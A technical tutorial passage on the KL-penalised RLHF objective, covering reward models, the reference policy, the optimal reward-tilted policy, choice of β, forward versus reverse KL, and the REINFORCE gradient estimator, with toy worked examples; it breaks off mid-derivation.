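# The KL-regularised RLHF objective: the reference policy, the REINFORCE gradient estimator and the choice of baseline

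## The RLHF objective and the models it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The score only approximates what people want, and a model trained on the score alone can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. The usual objective therefore also penalises distance from a fixed copy of the model, called the reference policy. Much of the technical work in RLHF concerns how to set this penalty and how to estimate the objective's gradient from a few noisy samples.

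### The probability of a whole response

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary that might come next. The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. If x is the prompt and the response y consists of tokens y₁ to y_T, then

π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y₁|x) × π_θ(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

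Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π_θ is the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. Products of many small numbers shrink fast, so in practice one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum of token log-probabilities.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the model starts out giving them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Response A is one token long. B and C are two tokens long and share their first token, which has probability 0.4. After that token, the model gives probability 0.75 to the token that completes B and 0.25 to the one that completes C, so B has probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and C has 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

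Real models have too many possible responses to sum over. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some tasks required 24 tokens of text. That makes nearly 10¹¹³ possible responses to each prompt, so averages over responses have to be estimated by sampling.

### From demonstrations to a reward

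Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this kind of training on prompts paired with good responses, usually written by people, and raises the probability of the tokens in those responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models built on GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

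*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Imitation also teaches the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones.

The reward model addresses this by learning from comparisons. It begins as the supervised model, with the layer that outputs token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and broke each ranking into pairs. For a pair in which the labeller preferred y_w to y_l, training minimises

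−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The difference between two rewards is then the model's estimate of the log-odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. In the toy case, let the rewards be 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that labellers prefer B to A about 73% of the time and C to A about 88% of the time.

This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The choice of zero point becomes important once rewards serve as weights in a gradient estimate. The rewards are also rough. In a cross-validation experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, not far below the 72.6% rate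 at which the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy generates its own responses instead of copying example answers. The reward model scores these responses, and each update makes high-scoring ones more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. InstructGPT's dataset for this stage held 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

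### The objective

The quantity that training maximises is

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ || π_ref)

E denotes an average, over prompts x from the training set and responses y sampled from the policy π_θ. The reference policy π_ref does not change during training. The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify one unit of divergence. For a single prompt, the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

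KL(π_θ || π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and the objective uses its average over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose training has moved the toy policy from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The log-ratio in the table is log(π_θ/π_ref), and the last column is computed with β = 1.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Reward | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio | Reward − log-ratio |
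|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.208 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.288 | 0.115 | 0.712 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.099 | 0.330 | 0.901 |

The sixth column adds up to 0.237 nats, which is the KL divergence. Average reward has doubled, from 0.5 to 1.0, so with β = 1 the objective stands at 1.0 − 0.237 = 0.763, against 0.5 for a policy that never left the reference. Going all the way to C would be a mistake at this price. A policy that always answers C earns a reward of 2 but pays log 10 = 2.303 nats, for a total of −0.303, which is worse than no training at all. At β = 0.1 the same policy scores 1.770 and easily beats the mixed one, at 0.976. (A formula gives the best distribution for any β.)

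The last column holds the KL-penalised reward,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and its average under the policy is the objective again, 0.763. Response A has a reward of zero and still comes out at 0.693, because the policy now produces it half as often as the reference would. A single log-ratio can be negative in this way. The average never is.

People often call the divergence a "KL distance", but it is not a true metric, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes in its chapter on regularisation. One reason is that the order of the arguments matters. Swapping the two distributions in the example gives 0.220 nats. RLHF uses the direction that averages over the policy's own responses, which many authors call reverse KL. In this direction, a response that the policy no longer produces adds nothing directly to the divergence, but one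 that the policy produces often and the reference gives almost no probability adds a great deal.

Ziegler and colleagues introduced this recipe for fine-tuning large pretrained language models on human comparisons, taking the KL constraint from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They applied it to continuing text in a given style and to summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues scaled it up for summarising Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the recipe to a wide range of instructions. For most of their models, they added a term that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text, because scores on some public benchmarks had fallen. Their labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT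 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons are good evidence for the pipeline as a whole but little evidence for the KL term in particular, since the two sides of each comparison differ in much more than the penalty.

In the formula, r can come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as matching the known answer to a mathematics problem or running unit tests on a program. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, treat training on human preferences and training on verified answers as the same loop of generation, assessment and update, with a different source of scores. One example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm common in training for reasoning. Its objective, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) write it in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*,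 keeps the KL penalty and can use scores from either a reward model or a verifier.

### What each model does

In each training step, the policy first generates a response to each prompt in a batch, sampling one token at a time from its own distribution. The reward model then scores each finished response with a single number. The reference model is used only to compute the log-probability of each token in these responses. Subtracting these values from the policy's log-probabilities gives the log-ratio in the penalty. An optimiser then updates the policy's parameters, leaving the reference model unchanged, and the updated policy generates the next batch of responses.

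Scoring a response is much quicker than writing one. These models are transformers, which can take a complete text and output the next-token distribution at every position in a single forward pass, or run through the network. Writing a response of 500 tokens takes 500 passes in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. The reference model's one pass per response still adds up over a long run, as Besta and colleagues note. But because the model is frozen, it needs no gradients or optimiser state, and engineers often store it at reduced numerical precision to save memory.

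The classical set-up uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It involves up to four models, and Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, describe the most common arrangement:

| Model | Starts as | Output | Trained in this stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Copy of the supervised model | A response, token by token | Yes |
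| Reference | Copy of the supervised model | Log-probability of each token in a finished response | No |
| Reward model | The trained reward model | One score for a finished response | No |
| Critic | Copy of the reward model | Expected reward, predicted from an unfinished response | Yes |

The critic is usually initialised from the reward model, and the two are easy to confuse. The reward model scores a finished response, and it is frozen to give the policy a fixed target. The critic predicts how well the current policy is likely to do from a given point in the response onwards. Its predictions go out of date as the policy improves, so it has to train alongside the policy. According to Santacroce and colleagues, PPO needs over three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning because it trains two large models and keeps two more in memory.

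Not every method needs all four. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts a policy and a reward model as the minimum, to which the KL penalty adds the reference and PPO adds a critic. An automatic check can replace the reward model, and an average of sampled rewards can replace the critic. With both changes, the only neural networks are the policy and the reference.

The reference is the supervised model rather than the raw pretrained one, partly for convenience. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, so the penalty starts at zero and grows only as training moves the policy. The better reason is that the reward model's scores are more trustworthy on text like the text it was trained on, and most of the responses that Ouyang and colleagues' labellers compared came from supervised models. Stiennon and colleagues say the KL term keeps the policy from producing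 text too unlike the reward model's training data, and also preserves variety by discouraging the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

Ziegler and colleagues did use the pretrained model as the reference for summarisation. This fits the same reasoning, because the pretrained model had also written the first responses for labellers to compare. In their style tasks, where they asked people to judge only style, they also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

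Distrust of the reward is a weaker reason for the KL penalty when a program checks the output, because a unit test applies the same standard to strange and ordinary solutions. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning turn the penalty off.

### One action or many

Text generation can be described in terms of reinforcement learning's states, actions and rewards in two ways. In the response-level description, the prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends once the response receives its reward. This is a bandit problem. In the token-level description, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far. The next state is deterministic because it is the current state with the new token appended.

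The reward model still gives only one score per response, which the token-level description assigns to the last token. The penalty can be split among the tokens, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. For response C, the reference gave the two tokens probabilities 0.4 and 0.25. The policy at (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) gives them 0.7 and 0.429, so the log-ratios are 0.560 and 0.539. With β = 1, the first token receives −0.560 and the second receives 2 − 0.539 = 1.461. Their sum is 0.901, which matches the value for C in the earlier table.

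The totals agree because RLHF does not discount rewards. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a factor below one, but in RLHF the score applies to the whole response and, as Lambert argues, there is no principled reason to weight some token positions less than others.

Early papers mix the two descriptions. Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a bandit but add a penalty at each token. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a time step but reward only complete summaries. Both descriptions are valid because the objective is the same. The practical difference is how credit is assigned to tokens. PPO's critic makes a prediction at every position, so each token in a response can get its own weight in the update, whereas methods without a critic generally give every token in a response the same weight.

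## What the KL penalty selects, and how its strength is set

At β = 1, the mixed policy (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) scored 0.763, slightly below the best possible score. The best policy has a simple formula, and most of the penalty's effects on a model, good and bad, follow from it.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is

J = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

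Because r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, since its values need not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now write the denominator as Z π*(y) and take log Z out of the sum:

J = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

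The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, because log z is at most z − 1 and so −KL(π || π*) is at most Σ_y (π*(y) − π(y)) = 0, with equality only when the two distributions match. The maximum is therefore β log Z, and only π* reaches it. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

For the toy prompt, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives:

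| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.77 |

The mixed policy's divergence from the β = 1 optimum is 0.004 nats, which is exactly its shortfall (0.7633 against 0.7675).

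With many prompts, each has its own Z and its own π*. A single network has to approximate every π*, so it may not reach them all, and training may also stop too early. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task with a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier. They estimated the optimum's average reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, PPO's reward was well below the estimate at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger divergences because the estimate required too many samples.

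The formula also holds one token at a time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimal probability of a token as its reference probability times exp(Q/β), normalised, where Q is the value of choosing that token. The value of a partial response is β times the log of the normalising sum. In the toy case at β = 1, the first token that B and C share has value log(0.75e + 0.25e²) = 1.357, while the reference policy's average reward from there is only 1.25. The difference is the reward gained by shifting probability from B towards C at the next token, minus the KL penalty for the shift. The optimal policy raises the shared token's probability from 0.4 to 0.72, although no reward has arrived by that point.

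### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. For exp(r/β) to be a likelihood, it must be the probability of some event, so the paper introduces one, roughly "this output is good", whose probability given response y is exp(r(y)/β). A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward can be above zero. If rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from every reward meets this condition and changes Z but not π*.

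In the example, subtracting 2 makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.081, 0.110 and 0.100, and dividing by their sum, 0.292, gives (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) again. The sum is the probability of a good output under the reference. Nobody can compute it for a real model, but its logarithm has a lower bound, E[r] − KL(π || π_ref), which is the RLHF objective at β = 1. Statisticians call this an evidence lower bound, and maximising it to approximate a posterior is variational inference. The gap between the bound and the logarithm is KL(π || π*).

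On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving β squares every likelihood, as if we had observed the same evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, and a weak one to an update on a nearly certain observation.

The analogy is most natural at β = 1, because reward differences are log-odds of preference. Under the model, the odds that a labeller prefers C to A are about 7.4 to 1, and π* multiplies the reference's odds of producing C rather than A by the same factor. At β = 0.1 the factor is 7.4¹⁰, or nearly 500 million. This counts one opinion as though ten independent labellers had each given it, which nothing in the preference data justifies. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on settings of this kind.

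They also draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. Methods that approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. Separating the target from the method of reaching it is useful whether or not one accepts their conclusion. For example, one could sample from π* without training, by drawing from the reference and keeping A, B and C with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. This keeps 29% of the draws in the toy case, but it would keep almost none for a real model at a small β, which is a good reason to train.

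### What happens to diversity

A response with zero probability under the reference has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. Language models seldom assign an exact zero, so in practice the rule acts as a price. For a rarer response 2 to become as probable as response 1, its reward has to be higher by

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

C is a third as likely as B under the reference and earns one more unit of reward, so it becomes more likely than B under the optimal policy once β falls below 1/log 3 = 0.91. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used this condition to predict that a simulated policy would switch from a common answer to a rarer one with higher reward at β ≈ 0.132. The switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

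The penalty does push towards variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative KL into two parts, the entropy of the policy (a measure of how spread out it is) and the average of log π_ref over the policy's responses. For the mixed policy these are 1.089 and −1.326, which add up to −0.237. The paper then argues that if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too, so the policy cannot collapse. This is true only in the strict sense that no probability reaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that are equally probable under the reference makes the higher-reward one e¹⁰⁰ times (more than 10⁴³ times) as probable as the other, so in practice the policy will never produce the lower-reward one.

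Equal rewards cause a different problem. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 to both B and C and 0 to A. Without a penalty, every split between B and C earns the maximum. With the penalty, the exponential factors cancel in the ratio of B to C, so B stays three times as likely as C at every β. As β approaches zero, π* approaches (0, 0.75, 0.25), which is the reference with the wrong answer removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and notes that it is the closest distribution over valid answers to the original model in KL. So if a model rarely uses one of two correct methods, lowering β will not make that method more common relative to the other.

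GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in RL-trained models to these two properties of the objective. As a test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that model almost never wrote 2, these runs collapsed further than the formula predicts. The objective therefore probably doesn't explain why the rarer answer disappears, although it does explain why training doesn't restore it.

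Dymetman offers one explanation for the extra collapse. If the network cannot represent the filtered model exactly, lowering β drives it towards a few valid outputs. This is plausible because an invalid answer lowers the objective by a full unit of reward, while each nat of lost variety lowers it by only β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to reward maximisation itself, which the KL term only opposes, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. Both explanations imply that a smaller β makes the collapse worse.

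GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving rare good answers a higher reward. Every response above a quality threshold gets the reward of a chosen "anchor" response, plus β times the anchor's log reference probability minus the response's own. With B as the anchor and β = 1, C's reward rises from 1 to 1 + log 3 = 2.10, and the optimum gives B and C equal probability. On the two-number task, many runs with the modified reward gave both answers about equally often. The gain was less clear on open-ended questions, where the modified reward with the usual KL penalty produced an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, against 3.96 for GRPO, and both figures had standard errors above 0.2.

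### Penalty and constraint

A fixed β sets a price on divergence. One could instead set a budget, and maximise E[r] subject to KL(π || π_ref) ≤ ε. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to the constraint and maximise

E[r] − β [KL(π || π_ref) − ε]

For any given β, the term βε is a constant, so the solution is π* again. It remains to find the β at which π* uses up exactly the budget. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, solve the constrained problem this way, with a budget that grows in proportion to the length of the response. (Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the one here.)

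In the toy case, a budget of 0.30 nats corresponds to β = 1 and a budget of 1.06 nats to β = 0.5. Above log 10 = 2.303 nats, the policy can always answer C, so the constraint no longer binds and the multiplier is zero. The multiplier is the rate at which average reward increases with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.30 to 1.06 nats increases average reward by 0.52, or 0.68 per nat, which lies between the two values of β.

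Every penalised optimum also solves some constrained problem, which is one reason people call the penalised version "KL-constrained". Ziegler and colleagues already wrote of a "KL constraint" when they added a penalty to the reward, and Brown and colleagues use similar language. But a fixed β does not cap the divergence. If all the rewards double, the penalised optimum moves further from the reference, while the constrained optimum stays where it is and the constraint's multiplier doubles.

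### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β to reach it:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

Here clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which clips to 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. If the KL were 6.6, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise to 0.101. No single update changes β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment.

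The rule turns the penalty into an approximate constraint, which the policy can overshoot. β keeps rising while the KL is above target, even if the KL is already falling. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control, starting from β = 0.05, in which reward began to drop midway because the policy had moved far from the reference and the KL term dominated. Without KL control, PPO reached a high reward at a much larger divergence.

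The idea of adjusting the KL coefficient during training came from PPO, as Lambert recounts. One version of PPO doubled or halved the coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target. Practitioners who still use the penalty have since returned to a small, fixed β.

### Why β does not carry over between runs

Published values of β vary widely. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. Lambert gives 0.05 for open-instruct, an open-source training codebase. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched for a starting value between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded runs whose KL divergence ended above 20 nats, because large divergences tended to come with repetitive, reward-hacking text. GX-Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1.

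These numbers are not comparable, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula for π*. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 at β = 1 give the same optimal policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 0.1, and that policy nearly always chooses C. When the optimal policy is close to the reference, its KL divergence from the reference is roughly σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the reference's responses. Doubling the reward scale at a fixed β therefore roughly quadruples the divergence.

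Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference's output, which gives β a stated scale. Many reward models have a different spread, and the spread of a checker that outputs 0 or 1 depends on how often the model succeeds. A KL target avoids the problem of reward scale, but its effect depends on the length of the output. Divergence adds up over tokens, so 10 nats over the 24 tokens of a style continuation is a much larger change per token than 10 nats over a long chain of reasoning.

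### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty so far has been the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. (Some training code penalises the forward KL by accident.) Using it on purpose gives a different optimum. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier Λ to make the probabilities add up to one, gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

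GX-Chen and colleagues derive this form, as does *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) in slightly different notation. Λ has to exceed the highest reward, and in general one finds it numerically. Here are both optima for the toy prompt:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Forward | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
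| Reverse | 0.1 | about 1 in 80 million | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Forward | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

At small β, the forward penalty leaves bad responses with much more probability than the reverse penalty does, because it grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference produces approaches zero. It also allows the policy to produce responses that the reference never does. If the reference were (0.6, 0.4, 0), the reverse penalty would keep C at zero, but the forward penalty at β = 1 would give C a probability of 0.3. Under either penalty, responses with equal rewards that the reference does produce keep the same ratio as in the reference, so switching direction does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

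Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one cluster of good answers, and forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this holds mainly when the model is too simple to fit its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match a two-peaked target by minimising either divergence. The labels are also easy to misapply in RLHF, because the whole objective amounts to minimising a reverse KL to π* when the penalty is reverse KL, but isn't equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target when the penalty is forward KL.

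Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, minimises a forward KL from the training data to the model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) compares the two directions in a model with an old skill and a new one. Minimising forward KL on new data alone drives the weight on the old skill to zero, while minimising reverse KL to a target that includes both skills preserves it. However, this comparison changes the target as well as the direction of the KL. By the paper's formula for skills that do not overlap, forward KL to the combined target would also preserve the old skill.

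### Clipping the log-ratio

Sampled responses occasionally have extreme log-ratios, and a few of these can dominate the average used in training. A common fix is to clip the log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ before multiplying by β. (This is separate from PPO's clipping, which applies to the ratio between the new policy and the one that generated the responses.) In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) derive a bound on the sampling error that is proportional to 1 + 2βτ for rewards between 0 and 1, so a smaller τ gives a steadier estimate. But clipping also shifts the objective by up to β times the average amount cut off, and more data does not remove this shift.

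In the toy example with β = 1 and τ = 1, clipping reduces the penalty for always answering C from 2.303 to 1, which raises its score from −0.303 to 1. The optimum of the unclipped objective scores only 0.85 under the same clipped penalty. Once a response's log-ratio passes τ, making that response more likely adds nothing to its penalty, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy where it has drifted furthest from the reference.

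Tang and colleagues suggest setting τ from the data, so that it clips a fraction of log-ratios that shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 prompts, four responses per prompt and a 95% confidence level, their rule clips the most extreme 14%. It minimises a worst-case bound for a fixed policy, and they call it a heuristic when the same sample is used both to choose τ and to evaluate the policy.

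## The REINFORCE estimator and why a baseline does not bias it

The formula for π* gives the best policy for each prompt, but a language model can only approach it by changing its parameters in small steps. Gradient ascent moves them along the gradient ∇J, the direction that raises the objective J fastest. The gradient has one partial derivative per parameter, and training estimates it from a few sampled responses.

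In supervised fine-tuning, the example texts stay the same as the parameters θ change, so one can differentiate the loss on each text and average the results. In reinforcement learning, θ affects the expected reward only by changing which responses the policy produces. The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, so differentiating the rewards in a batch of samples gives zero instead of the gradient of the expected reward.

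### The log-derivative trick

For a single prompt, again with x dropped from the notation, the expected reward is Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y). Only the probabilities depend on θ, so

∇E[r] = Σ_y r(y) ∇π_θ(y)

Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because the terms lack the factor π_θ(y) that would make it an average over the policy's responses. The chain rule supplies the factor. Since ∇ log π_θ(y) = ∇π_θ(y)/π_θ(y), one can replace ∇π_θ(y) with π_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y):

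∇E[r] = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) = E[r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)]

The vector ∇ log π_θ(y) is called the score function, or score, which is different from the reward model's score. It points in the direction that makes response y more probable, and backpropagation computes it as in supervised fine-tuning. To estimate the gradient, we sample a response and multiply its score by its reward. This uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a unit test or a neural network.

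Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of algorithms REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the score.

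The average of the score under the policy is zero, because probabilities always add up to one:

E[∇ log π_θ(y)] = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0

Most of the results below depend on this fact.

For the toy prompt, let the model have one parameter per response, its logit. The policy exponentiates the three logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. The score of a sampled response then has the entry 1 − π(y) for that response's own logit, and minus the probability of each other response for the other two. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, the values are:

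| Response | Probability | Reward | Score (entries for A, B, C) | Squared length of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) | 0.86 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9) | 1.26 |

Averaging the scores with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives zero in every entry. Multiplying each score by its reward before averaging gives the gradient, (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15), which lowers A and raises B and C.

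### What the KL term adds

The full objective is the average of the KL-penalised reward R(y) = r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)). This R does depend on θ, through log π_θ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇R(y)

Neither the reward nor the reference depends on θ, so ∇R(y) = −β ∇ log π_θ(y). The sum containing ∇R is therefore −β times the average score, which is zero. Applying the log-derivative trick to what remains gives

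∇J = E[(r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))) ∇ log π_θ(y)]

The training code should treat the bracket as a constant, even though its value depends on the current parameters. Differentiating it would add −β ∇ log π_θ(y), which is zero-mean noise, to the estimate from each sample. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found open-source code that differentiates the log-ratio and leaves it out of the bracket, which adds this noise without applying the KL penalty.

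In the toy model, the derivative of J with respect to a response's logit is π(y)(R(y) − E[R]). At the mixed policy (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) with β = 1, the KL-penalised rewards are 0.693, 0.712 and 0.901, with an average of 0.763, so the gradient is (−0.021, −0.020, 0.041). Response B's raw reward of 1 equals the average raw reward, so without the penalty the gradient for its logit would be zero. The penalty makes it slightly negative, because the policy already produces B more often than the reference does and B's optimal probability is 0.38, slightly below its current 0.4.

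### The algorithm

1. Draw a batch of prompts, and sample one or more responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model or an automatic check to get r(x, y).
3. Run the policy and the reference model over the finished responses, and compute the KL-penalised reward, R(x, y).
4. Choose a baseline b for each response without using that response, and compute the advantage, R(x, y) − b.
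5. Treating the advantage as a constant, differentiate −(R(x, y) − b) log π_θ(y|x) and average over the batch. The minus sign is there because optimisers minimise.
6. Update the policy's parameters, discard the responses, and return to step 1.

Step 6 keeps training on-policy: the derivation assumes that the responses come from exactly the policy that the update changes.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) apply the estimator to RLHF in this form. They prefer the response-level description because only complete responses receive a reward.

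The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the batches that could be drawn is the true gradient. Williams proved this for REINFORCE algorithms in general, but gave no general proof that they converge. In simulations they usually converged to a local maximum, with a small chance of settling elsewhere. A single estimate can still be far from the true gradient. Averaging over n independent samples divides the variance by n, but each extra sample requires another slow generation.

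### Weights for individual tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its score is a sum too. Write s_t for the gradient of the log-probability of token t given the text before it. Let R_t be token t's share of the KL-penalised reward: −β times its log-ratio, plus the reward r at the last token, T. The response-level estimate is then a product of two sums,

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

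and multiplying it out pairs every token's reward with every token's score.

Half of these pairs contribute only noise. Take a pair R_j s_t in which j comes before t. Once the text before token t is fixed, so is R_j, and the only thing left to chance is token t itself. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one, so s_t averages to zero given that text. Hence

E[R_j s_t | text before t] = R_j E[s_t | text before t] = 0

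The choice of a token cannot change a KL term that came before it. Dropping these pairs leaves

∇J = E[Σ_t s_t (R_t + R_t₊₁ + … + R_T)]

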